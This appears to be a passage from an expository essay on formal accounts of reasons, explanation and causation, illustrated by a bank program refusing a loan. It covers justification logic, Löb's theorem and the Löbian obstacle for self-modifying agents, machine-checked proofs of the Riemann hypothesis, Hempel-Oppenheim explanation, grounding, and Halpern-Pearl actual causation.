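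The search is harder still if the conclusion is itself about reasons, as in "if x is a reason for F, then x+y is a reason for F". Kuznets showed in 2000 that for several justification logics, including the Logic of Proofs, this problem belongs to a class called Π₂ᵖ. Here, that means the answer is "yes" if, for every assignment of truth values that makes the conclusion false, a short derivation shows that the assignment breaks the laws for reasons. In 2007 Robert Milnikel proved that for some of these logics the problem is as hard as anything in that class, and Buss and Kuznets later generalised the result. *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2015) shows that the problem for the basic logic J stays in the same class when formulas can also give the probability that something is a reason.

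All these results concern the worst case, and a modern solver would handle a loan file of a few dozen facts almost instantly. But they do suggest that the bank's program should supply the term. The program has to find a ground before it can refuse a loan, so recording the term takes little extra work. An auditor without the term has to repeat the search and may find a different ground, such as the missing guarantor when the program had relied on the default.

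### Knowledge that an agent could not work out

Epistemic logic does not represent the computation needed to draw a conclusion. An agent in S5 knows everything that follows from what it knows, which logicians call logical omniscience. An agent that knows the rules of chess therefore also knows a perfect strategy, and one that knows the product of two enormous primes knows the primes.

Logical omniscience is hard to remove because even the longest argument consists of easy steps. An agent that cannot take an easy step is hardly rational, but one that can take them all eventually reaches every consequence of what it knows. Some logicians have added a filter to the possible worlds, such as a list of the facts that the agent is aware of. Artemov and Kuznets object that these filters usually either make the agent irrational or leave much of its omniscience in place. The filters also do not explain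 why an adult can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe but not at chess. The rules of both games determine a best strategy, but finding it takes much more work in chess.

Artemov and Kuznets therefore propose to measure the work. Let A be a formula stating that the agent knows F, and let |A| be its length. They define two tests for a logic of knowledge:

- Weak test: there is a polynomial P such that, for every valid A, F has a proof no longer than P(|A|).
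- Strong test: there is a polynomial-time program that takes any valid A and constructs a proof of F.

Ordinary epistemic logic almost certainly fails both tests. K_i F is only one symbol longer than F, so the logic would pass the weak test only if every valid formula had a proof not much longer than itself. NP and co-NP would then be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

They then add information to the operator in stages. If it includes the number of reasoning steps, the logic passes the weak test, but only when proof length is measured by the number of formulas, regardless of their length. If it also shows how the steps fit together, the logic passes the weak test with a more realistic measure of length, though a program must still guess which axioms the reasoning starts from. If it names the axioms too, the program no longer has to guess, and the logic passes the strong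 test. The resulting notation is the Logic of Proofs without sums, so a term like [b·[[c·p]·g]] contains enough information to recover the argument efficiently.

One example is the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, produced a term for the theorem from which a computer can rebuild and verify the proof, though a human probably cannot. By contrast, stating Fermat's Last Theorem alone never helped anyone know that it was true.

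Applied to explanations, this criterion would require the bank to send a term short enough to check. The tests are too loose to enforce that, because a polynomial bound describes how the required resources grow across all formulas, and no single letter from the bank can violate it. The bound also grows with the length of the assertion, so a bank that sent a term of a million symbols would get a correspondingly larger allowance. A specification needs actual numbers, such as a hundred symbols and one second on a named checker. If each letter in a term and each application counts as one, [a·d] has length 3 and [b·[[c·p]·g]] has length 7, so honest explanations of small decisions would pass easily.

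The limit should not be based on the length of a good letter, since formal proofs are usually longer than human ones. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Artemov and Kuznets also consider only knowledge of theorems and leave reasoning from assumptions to future work. A refusal always rests on assumptions, such as that the payslips are genuine, and a short term does not show that those assumptions are true.

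### A proof and the promise of a proof

Suppose the bank keeps the term to itself and sends only a guarantee that its program has found one. The guarantee would be worth less than the term even if nobody lied or made a mistake. The reason comes from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so PA has a formula Prf(n, F) that means "n is the code of a proof of F". For each particular number n, PA proves

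Prf(n, F) → F.

For any particular number n, PA proves the conditional "if n is the code of a proof of F, then F". If n is the code of a proof of F, then PA proves F and therefore the conditional. If it is not, PA can prove this by calculation, and the conditional again follows. The factivity law t : F → F is therefore safe when t stands for a particular proof.

Now let □F mean that some number n is the code of a proof of F. As a general principle, □F → F is stronger than the separate cases taken together. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that PA proves □F → F only if it already proves F. Although PA can check each proof individually, it therefore has no general proof that whatever it proves is true.

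Löb's argument uses three facts about provability. If PA proves F, it also proves □F. PA proves □(F → H) → (□F → □H). And PA proves □F → □□F. It also uses Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, which provides a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → F. Assume that PA proves □F → F. Then it proves each of these:

1. □S → □(□S → F) (because S implies □S → F)
2. □S → (□□S → □F) (from 1)
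3. □S → □□S (the third fact)
4. □S → □F (from 2 and 3)
5. □S → F (from 4 and the assumption)
6. S (from 5, because S is equivalent to it)
7. □S (from 6, by the first fact)
8. F (from 5 and 7)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to artificial agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it has to reason in general terms that the successor will take only actions it has proved good, and that those actions will therefore be good. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent cannot prove this last step, which is an instance of □F → F.

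An agent can prove that a successor's theorems are true if the successor has weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the one before. Another approach is to stop requiring proof. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in a precise sense, trusts its own future probabilities.

The obstacle disappears if the successor hands over its proof before acting, because the first agent can check it like any other proof. The same holds for two banks' agents that reason from the same axioms. Each can accept the other's reasons case by case, but cannot prove that it should accept every conclusion for which the other has a proof.

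Löb's theorem is not an obstacle in the loan case. PA can prove that propositional logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and an agent could redo the search itself. The theorem matters when an agent has to trust whatever a reasoner as powerful as itself might prove. Even then, the agent may trust the other because of its track record, as people do. Unlike a proof, which is evidence about the claim, a track record is evidence about the other agent.

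### The Riemann hypothesis as a checked reason

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. The proof had no accompanying paper to explain it and consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. In Lean, as in Coq, a proof is a term, and a program called a kernel checks that the term proves the statement. The release was therefore a very large example of t : F, though in a much richer logic.

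A day later, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They did so after confirming that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the result. One of these checkers went through the full proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Those axioms have the same role here as the constant specification in justification logic.

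Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee is "relative to set theory". It must rest on assumptions from outside the logic because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove that all its own theorems are true.

Confirming what a proof proves is a substantive part of checking it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before the claim that a proof has been checked in Lean means much. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could wrongly assume so. An auditor could make the same mistake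 with a bank by accepting a valid term for "the applicant has a default" as a reason for the refusal.

The code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper, in which case the check supports the theorem but not the written argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

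On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check, including a five-hour run with six kernels. Either version would satisfy a requirement that the reason come with a machine-checkable term.

Mathematicians may still not know why the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities left it to others to explain the new ideas. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them and put this one last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years, according to Torres. Alpöge had not mastered all the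 mathematics either. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he wrote that he could not produce anything readable and bet that most of the proof was unnecessary.

Some mathematicians would not say that they know the result. A week before the release, Benjamin Friedman wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He holds that he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Few people meet that standard for most of the mathematics they use. Still, it makes a distinction that a machine check can blur, since the checker may have verified every step while the recipient has only the verdict.

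Mathematicians do have an outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. A zero to the right of the critical line would make certain weighted sums over the primes large. The hard estimate shows that these sums are too small for such a zero to exist, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. This partly explains why the hypothesis is true, but not why the estimate holds.

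Rubinstein has begun to fill that gap with a 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of several AI models. In the draft of 22 November, he derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. Readers can therefore follow the last part of the argument, but they still depend on the Lean proof for the rest.

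The shorter Lean proof may help, but its length is a poor guide to how much people can learn from it. Sernau and colleagues also made a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times the length of the compact one. A specification that limited only the length of the term would favour the version that is harder to read.

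## Ruling out reasons to believe that do not say why

A checker that accepts [a·d] : R, the derivation of the refusal from the default, will also accept a derivation from the refusal letter. Let L be "the bank has sent the applicant a refusal letter", h the letter, and f the bank's procedure, which sends such letters only after a refusal. The premises f : (L → R) and h : L give [f·h] : R by the application law. This term is as short as [a·d], it contains no sums, and its premises are true. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan does not learn the reason from [f·h].

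The letter exists only because of the refusal, so it cannot explain the refusal. *A Logic of Knowing Why* (Xu, Wang and Studer, 2016) uses the example of a flagpole to distinguish a reason for believing something from a reason why it is so. Someone who knows the time and place can work out the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high.

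Aristotle made the same point with two arguments about the planets, which Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, set side by side:

- Heavenly bodies that do not twinkle are near. The planets do not twinkle. So the planets are near.
- Heavenly bodies that are near do not twinkle. The planets are near. So the planets do not twinkle.

Both arguments are valid, and Aristotle accepted all their premises. A checker that tests only validity and truth cannot tell them apart. But only the argument that starts from nearness explains its conclusion, since nearness is why the planets don't twinkle. Aristotle called this kind of argument a demonstration and said that it gives knowledge of why something is so, while the other gives only knowledge that it is so.

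### Explanation as a kind of argument

The best-known attempt to define explanation by its logical form is Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, because the glass warms up and expands before the mercury does. The explanation consists of general laws about heat and expansion, together with particular facts about this thermometer, and what happened follows from them. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". It has four conditions:

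1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The statements in the explanans are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans, the statements offered as the explanation. They rejected this because new evidence could then make a correct explanation incorrect. Instead, they required the explanans to be true. If the recorded default turns out to be a clerical error, "the applicant failed to repay a debt" was never part of a correct explanation, but "the register listed a default" can still be part of one.

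Hempel and Oppenheim had more trouble saying what a law is. They wanted fundamental laws to hold universally and to mention no particular thing, so a rule about one bank doesn't qualify. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, points out that Galileo's law of falling bodies doesn't either, since it mentions the Earth, so they had to count it as a derived law. Their criteria also admit statements that are true only by accident. Suppose it is true that no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and that no sphere of enriched uranium does. The two statements have the same form, but the uranium one is a matter of law, because such a sphere would be far above the critical mass, while the gold one is true only because nobody happens to have made such a sphere.

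A bank can avoid part of this problem by listing the rules that its agent applies, so the checker only has to look them up. But the procedure for sending letters is also one of the bank's rules, so someone has to decide that it does not belong on the list.

### How a law about light explains a refused loan

Hempel and Oppenheim also gave a formal definition of explanation. Its explanans is a pair (T, C), where T is a true general theory and C is a true statement about particular things, without "all" or "some". The explanandum E is also a statement about particular things, and it must follow from T and C together but not from C alone.

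They saw that this was not enough. Let T be "all metals conduct heat well" and E be "Mount Everest is snowcapped". One consequence of T is "if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well". Let C say that if this consequence is true, then Mount Everest is snowcapped. C is true because Mount Everest is snowcapped, and E follows from T and C. To exclude such cases, they required that someone could in principle verify C without thereby verifying E or refuting T. More exactly, T must be compatible with some set of basic sentences that implies C but not E. A basic sentence says that a named thing has or lacks a certain property, or that a certain relation holds or does not hold between named things.

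Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on explanation*, proved that even this definition lets almost any theory explain almost any particular fact. One of their constructions, which Salmon sets out line by line, works just as well for the loan. Let j be the applicant and m the Moon, and use three predicates:

- V(x): x never travels faster than light.
- Q(x): x is left-handed.
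- R(x): the bank refuses x a loan.

The starting law is ∀x V(x), "nothing ever travels faster than light", where ∀x means "for every x". The explanandum is R(j), which is true. The construction first weakens the law to

T′: ∀x∀y [V(x) ∨ (Q(y) → R(y))].

This says that for any x and y, either x never outruns light or, if y is left-handed, the bank refuses y a loan. T′ is true because its first half holds of everything. The particular statement is

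C: (V(m) ∨ ¬Q(j)) → R(j),

which is true because R(j) is. The derivation then runs:

1. V(m) ∨ (Q(j) → R(j)) (from T′, putting m for x and j for y)
2. V(m) → R(j) (from C)
3. ¬Q(j) → R(j) (from C)
4. (Q(j) → R(j)) → R(j) (from 3, since the applicant either is left-handed or is not)
5. R(j) (from 1, 2 and 4)

The remaining requirement is about verification. The basic sentences ¬V(m) (the Moon has at some time moved faster than light) and Q(j) (the applicant is left-handed) together make the "if" part of C false, so C follows from them. They do not entail R(j) or contradict T′. The definition is therefore satisfied, and under it a consequence of the law about light explains why the bank refused the loan. Salmon traces the problem to the step from "p" to "p or q", where q can be anything. In Section 1, the same feature of ordinary logic let the day of the week count as a reason for the refusal.

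Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, noticed that the construction depends on a falsehood. The Moon has never outrun light, so nobody could verify C in the way described. Kaplan therefore required C to be a list of true basic sentences joined by "and". E must be a basic sentence or several joined by "or", and it must still follow from T and C but not from C alone. A theory also explains whatever follows from the sentences it explains directly. Under this definition, T′ no longer explains the refusal, because no list of true basic sentences, combined with T′, implies R(j) unless the list already contains R(j).

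Kaplan tested the new definition against three requirements. If a theory explains a fact, any theory that implies the first must explain that fact too. Whatever follows from explained facts must also count as explained. And in at least one language, some theory must explain one true fact and fail to explain another. The old definition could not meet the last requirement together with either of the others, but the new one meets all three. Though it sounds weak, the last requirement is the one that guards against cases like the loan and the speed of light. The writer of a specification can test for it by checking whether the specification lets the lending rule explain yesterday's weather.

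Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. The statement C in the construction is equivalent to

(¬V(m) ∨ R(j)) ∧ (Q(j) ∨ R(j)),

and each half follows from R(j), the very thing that needs explaining. Kim's additional conditions prohibit this. Morgan (1970), in *Kim on Deductive Explanation*, then showed that a very similar construction trivialises Hempel and Oppenheim's definition even with Kim's conditions added.

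Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that a rule against any part of an explanation containing any part of what it explains would exclude almost every explanation. The refusal, R, is equivalent to (D ∨ R) ∧ (¬D ∨ R), where D is the default. The half ¬D ∨ R follows from the lending rule, but the half D ∨ R follows from the default alone, so in this sense the statement that there is a default already contains part of the refusal. Every explanation of a particular fact that needs another particular fact divides up in the same way.

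Salmon regards the problem as a technical defect with a technical fix. He may be right about the speed of light example, but the fix doesn't rule out the refusal letter. Let the theory be "whenever the bank sends someone a refusal letter, it has refused that person a loan", and let C be "the bank sent j a refusal letter". This pair satisfies Kaplan's definition just as the rule about defaults does.

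### Wrong direction and idle facts

The letter is similar to the counterexamples that Salmon collects in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. A storm follows a sharp drop in a barometer's reading, but the drop does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position of the moon but could not explain them. These cases are evidence against Hempel and Oppenheim's view that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether we already know the event happened.

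A rule that the explanans must come before the explanandum would exclude the letter. It would also exclude deriving an eclipse from the later positions of the sun, earth and moon, which the laws of motion permit just as well as deriving it from their earlier positions. Hempel considered such a rule but declined to adopt it. The rule would still allow the barometer's fall, which precedes the storm without explaining it. Similarly, if a bank's program finds a default, shows a red flag on the clerk's screen and refuses the loan a moment later, the flag precedes the refusal but does not explain it.

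Sylvain Bromberger tried to determine the direction of explanation from the form of the law. A pendulum's period can be calculated from the length of its string, and the length from the period, but only the length explains the period. Bromberger looked for true laws of the form "no A is B unless C". "No simple pendulum has this period unless its string has this length" is true. The reverse, "no pendulum has a string of this length unless it swings with this period", is false, because a pendulum at rest can have the same string. The method depends on finding an exception in one direction, and there is none if a bank sends a refusal letter after every refusal and at no other time. Salmon reports a 1974 critique by Paul Teller, which argues that the method fails even within its intended range.

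Other counterexamples get the direction of explanation right but cite irrelevant facts. Someone casts a spell over a sample of table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. The law that all hexed table salt dissolves in water is true, and the deduction from it is valid. John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant, which follows from the law that no man who takes them becomes pregnant. The loan agent could similarly explain its refusal by saying that the applicant has a default and applied on a Tuesday, and that it refuses all such applicants.

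Salmon notes that several technical devices can block such cases when the laws have no exceptions. An obvious one is to delete a condition from the law and check whether the law is still true. All table salt dissolves, hexed or not, so this test rules out the spell, and it rules out the mention of Tuesday for the same reason. It does not rule out the refusal letter, because deleting the letter from "everyone who gets a refusal letter has had a loan refused" leaves "everyone has had a loan refused", which is false. A specification therefore needs separate conditions for relevance and direction.

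It may also have to relax the demand for a valid deduction. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and the earlier infection explains it. But only about a quarter of those people develop paresis, so nobody could have deduced it from the infection. An agent that makes some decisions partly at random would raise the same difficulty.

### Direction from logical form

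Some logicians have replaced "follows from" with a one-way relation. In the logic of ground, which the philosopher Kit Fine did much to develop, some truths hold in virtue of others. When A and B are true, they together ground "A and B", and A grounds "A or B". No truth helps to ground itself. Irrelevant facts cannot simply be added to a ground. For example, D grounds D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G), but D and the day of the week together do not.

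Under these rules, the direction depends on the structure of the sentences, as simpler truths ground more complex ones. The logician Francesca Poggiolesi turns this idea, which goes back to Bernard Bolzano, into a definition of complete grounds. Roughly, they are simpler than the truth they ground, they imply it, and their falsity would imply its falsity. Poggiolesi and Francesco Genco have extended the approach to mathematical proofs that explain their conclusions, which also use definitions.

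In the loan case, Fine counts the default by itself as a full ground of D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G), and the missing income and guarantor together as another. For Poggiolesi, when both halves of an "or" statement are true, its complete ground contains both. The bank could therefore mention only the default under a specification based on Fine's notion, but would also have to mention the missing income and guarantor under one based on Poggiolesi's.

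Neither approach can identify the grounds for the refusal. R is a single symbol with no internal structure, and the rule that connects it to D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G) is a fact about a bank, not a rule of logic. L is also a single symbol, so logical form cannot show whether the letter depends on the refusal or the refusal on the letter. Defining "refused" as having a default or lacking both income and a guarantor would give R grounds, but it would treat an event in a computer as a matter of definition.

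### Direction as a premise

For links between events, Alexander Bochman's logical theory of causality adds a separate symbol. In the account that Eelink and colleagues give of it, φ ⇒ ψ means that knowing *that* φ is true leads to knowing *why* ψ is true. The user writes down a list of causal rules, and the logic derives others. For the loan, the list could be:

- D ⇒ R
- (¬I ∧ ¬G) ⇒ R
- R ⇒ L

The laws for ⇒ are those of ordinary implication, except that φ ⇒ φ does not hold automatically, so the refusal does not explain itself. D ⇒ L follows by chaining two rules, which is correct because the default explains why the letter went out. L ⇒ R does not follow, even though everyone who sees the letter can infer the refusal.

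This excludes the letter, but only because the bank did not list L ⇒ R. That rule can also follow from others. Suppose the bank treats the letter as needing no explanation, L ⇒ L, and adds the harmless-looking rule L ⇒ (L → R). Together they give L ⇒ (L ∧ (L → R)), and since R follows from the right-hand side, L ⇒ R. Eelink and colleagues give an example of this form and respond by allowing only single facts or their negations as effects in causal rules. A specification can adopt that restriction without losing anything, and a program can enforce it.

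Superfluous facts are still a problem. Under one of Bochman's laws, if φ implies ψ and ψ ⇒ χ, then φ ⇒ χ. Since "a default and a Tuesday" implies "a default", it follows from D ⇒ R that (D ∧ T) ⇒ R, where T again stands for an application on a Tuesday. Bochman's arrow has the right direction, but it still allows irrelevant details like the hex in the hexed salt example, so it also needs a rule against superfluous facts.

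Circular explanations cause a further problem. Suppose two neighbouring houses can each catch fire from the other. Bochman's theory allows both to be burning even though nothing started a fire, because each fire explains the other. Similarly, if two banks each refuse anyone the other has refused, both could refuse an applicant for no other reason.

Eelink and colleagues exclude such circles with a causal system, which consists of causal rules, external premises and observations. The external premises are facts that need no explanation within the subject at hand. In a possible situation, or causal world, the rules must derive everything that is true from the external premises that hold there. If no fire started, the rules cannot derive a burning house, so the circular situation is not a causal world.

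Their main example is a road that runs through a field with a sprinkler in it. Clouds bring rain, and a sensor turns the sprinkler on when it is sunny. Either rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet, and a wet road is slippery. The external premises are that it is cloudy or that it is not, and that everything else is in its normal state (no rain, sprinkler off, road dry) unless a rule changes it. This leaves two causal worlds:

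| Sky | Rain | Sprinkler | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy | yes | off | wet and slippery |
| sunny | no | on | wet and slippery |

If the system observes rain, only the cloudy world remains. It then knows *that* the sky is cloudy and the sprinkler is off, but not *why* the sprinkler is off, because it reasoned from the rain back to the clouds. The general definition is that a system knows that φ if φ is true in every causal world that fits the observations, and knows why φ if φ is true in every causal world, whether or not it fits them.

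Suppose the external premises for the loan allow each of D, I and G to be true or false, and allow a refusal or a letter only if a rule produces it. The system then has the eight worlds of Section 1, five of which contain a refusal. Observing the letter leaves those five, so the system knows that the bank refused the loan but not why, which is the right result.

Unfortunately, it reaches the same verdict if it observes the default. Eelink and colleagues say informally that observing an external premise gives knowledge of why it holds and why its effects do, but under their formal definition, no observation can give the system new knowledge of why something holds. To get the intended result, one has to enter the applicant's file among the external premises, replacing "D may be true or false" with D. The refusal then occurs in every remaining world, and the system knows why it occurred. A specification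 in this style therefore needs two lists, one of the facts the agent based its decision on and one of what the checker learned afterwards.

The definition is also permissive. Even with no observations, the system counts as knowing why the road is wet, since either rain or the sprinkler must have caused it. A loan applicant might object if a bank used the same reasoning to claim that it knows why it refused the loan when it knows only that one of its grounds applied.

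The direction remains a premise, as it does in Judea Pearl's structural causal models, which Eelink and colleagues interpret as causal systems. But an auditor can test it. Eelink and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of an outside intervention requires knowing why things happen. If the arrow runs from R to L, putting a refusal letter in an envelope will not change the bank's decision, while adding a default to a clean file will turn a loan into a refusal. An auditor can try both on a copy of the agent. However, deleting the applicant's default in the loan case would change nothing, as Section 1 showed.

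## Naming the causes of a decision

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the fact in question. By this test, nothing in the loan application caused the refusal, because no single change to the file would have led to a loan. It would be absurd for the bank to report that. The best-known fix for the but-for test is a definition that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and updated in 2005. The version used here is the simpler one from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

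### Equations and interventions

The definition needs a structural causal model, which consists of:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model (a context, u, gives a value to each of them);
- endogenous variables, whose values the model works out;
- one equation for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from other variables.

The equations may not run in a circle, so a context settles every value. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the context for our applicant sets D = 1, I = 0 and G = 0. The remaining equations are

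R := D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G)
L := R

where L is the refusal letter. The sign := has a direction, unlike ↔. An intervention, written [X ← x], deletes the equation for X and puts X = x in its place, leaving the other equations alone. Thus [L ← 0] destroys the letter but not the refusal, while [D ← 0, I ← 1] produces a loan and no letter. The letter is therefore not a cause of the refusal.

### When a set of facts is a cause

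Let X = x stand for one or more facts, such as "D = 1 and I = 0". These facts are an actual cause of an outcome F, in a given model and context, if they meet three conditions:

- AC1. X = x and F are both true.
- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that F is false after [X ← x′, W ← w].
- AC3. No smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that the variables in a set W, which may be empty, can be held at their actual values while X changes. AC3 removes irrelevant facts from a cause, so if dropping a cigarette is a cause of a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing is not.

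For the loan, the possible changes to the applicant's file are few enough to list:

| Facts changed | D | I | G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| income | 1 | 1 | 0 | refused |
| guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1 | refused |
| income and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 1 | refused |
| default and income | 0 | 1 | 0 | granted |
| default and guarantor | 0 | 0 | 1 | granted |
| all three | 0 | 1 | 1 | granted |

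Freezing variables makes no difference here, because D, I and G do not depend on one another. Apart from the refusal itself, which trivially passes the test, there are two causes: the default together with the low income, and the default together with the missing guarantor. AC3 rules out all three facts together as a cause. Halpern calls each fact in either pair "part of a cause".

The older versions of the definition give a different answer because they allow W to take values that it did not actually have. If we suppose there was no default, income decides the outcome, so the low income counts as a cause by itself. In this way, all three facts become causes. Halpern makes the same comparison with a forest fire after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. The modified definition treats the two together as the cause if either would have been enough to start the fire, and treats each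 as a cause if both were needed. The older versions call each a cause in both cases, so they do not distinguish between them. A specification that asks for "the causes in the sense of Halpern and Pearl" must therefore specify the version.

### Which check came first

Frozen variables matter when one ground prevents another from operating. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, yet most people call her throw the cause. The model needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. If we freeze that variable at its actual value, "no", and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. A similar argument can't show that Billy's throw is a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit and the definition does not allow us to freeze it at a miss.

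The two programs from Section 1 have the same structure. Let A mean "the program refuses at the default check" and B "the program refuses at the income check". In both programs, R := A ∨ B. The other equations depend on the order of the checks:

- Defaults first: A := D and B := ¬A ∧ ¬I ∧ ¬G.
- Income first: B := ¬I ∧ ¬G and A := ¬B ∧ D.

The two programs reach the same decision on every possible file. For our applicant, the defaults-first program has A = 1 and B = 0. If we freeze B at 0 and clear the default, A becomes 0 and the program grants the loan. The default is now a cause by itself, and the low income and missing guarantor are not part of any cause. In the income-first program, B = 1 and A = 0. If we freeze A at 0, either raising the income or adding a guarantor leads to a loan. The low income and the missing guarantor are then each a cause, and the default is not.

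Epistemic logic could not distinguish these programs, and justification logic could only if someone supplied the right term. Here someone still has to supply the right equations, but this is an improvement because an auditor can read the order of the checks from the code or find it by experiment.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an imaginary bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one, so neither Alice's gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan and changing her credit does not, so this reasoning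 correctly identifies her gender as the cause.

### What explains the refusal to someone who knows part of the file

A cause may be useless as an explanation to someone who already knows about it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not the effects of asbestos needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job.

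Their definition therefore refers to a set 𝒦, which contains the contexts that the recipient considers possible. The clauses below follow the restatement by Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, which uses the modified definition of cause. X = x is an explanation of F relative to 𝒦 if:

- EX1(a). In every context in 𝒦 where X = x and F are true, at least one of the facts in X = x is a cause of F or part of one.
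- EX1(b). In every context in 𝒦, F is true after [X ← x].
- EX2. No smaller part of X satisfies both EX1(a) and EX1(b).
- EX3. X = x and F are both true in at least one context in 𝒦.

The explanation is nontrivial if it also satisfies:

- EX4. In at least one context in 𝒦, F is true and X = x is not.

Take an applicant who knows the lending rule, her low income and her lack of a guarantor, but has no idea whether the register lists a default. For her, 𝒦 has two contexts, one with D = 1 and one with D = 0, both with I = 0 and G = 0. Using the plain model without A and B, "there is a default on file" does as follows:

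1. Where D = 1, the default is part of a cause, together with the low income. EX1(a) holds.
2. Setting D to 1 leads to a refusal in both contexts. EX1(b) holds.
3. There is no smaller set of facts to consider except the empty one, which contains no part of a cause. EX2 holds.
4. The context with D = 1 satisfies EX3, and the one with D = 0 satisfies EX4, since the bank refuses there too.

The default is thus a nontrivial explanation. The low income also passes EX1 to EX3, because she has no guarantor in either context, and so does the missing guarantor. But both fail EX4, since she knows about them already. The same calculation for other recipients gives this:

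| The recipient knows the rule, the refusal and | Contexts in 𝒦 | Nontrivial explanations |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 5 | the default; the low income and missing guarantor together |
| the default | 4 | the low income and missing guarantor together |
| the low income and missing guarantor | 2 | the default |
| the whole file | 1 | none |

The definition selects whichever ground the recipient does not already know. This suits an applicant who wants to know every obstacle to getting a loan. It is odder as an answer to "why?", because she could already have deduced the refusal from what she knew, and the default adds a second ground when the first was sufficient.

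The order of the checks removes some of this oddity. If the applicant knows that the program looks at income first, the default is not part of any cause, so it fails EX1(a), and nothing new explains the refusal to her because she already knows why. An auditor may know the whole file but not which check came first. If the model includes A and B and both orders are possible, "the program refused at the default check" is a nontrivial explanation for the auditor.

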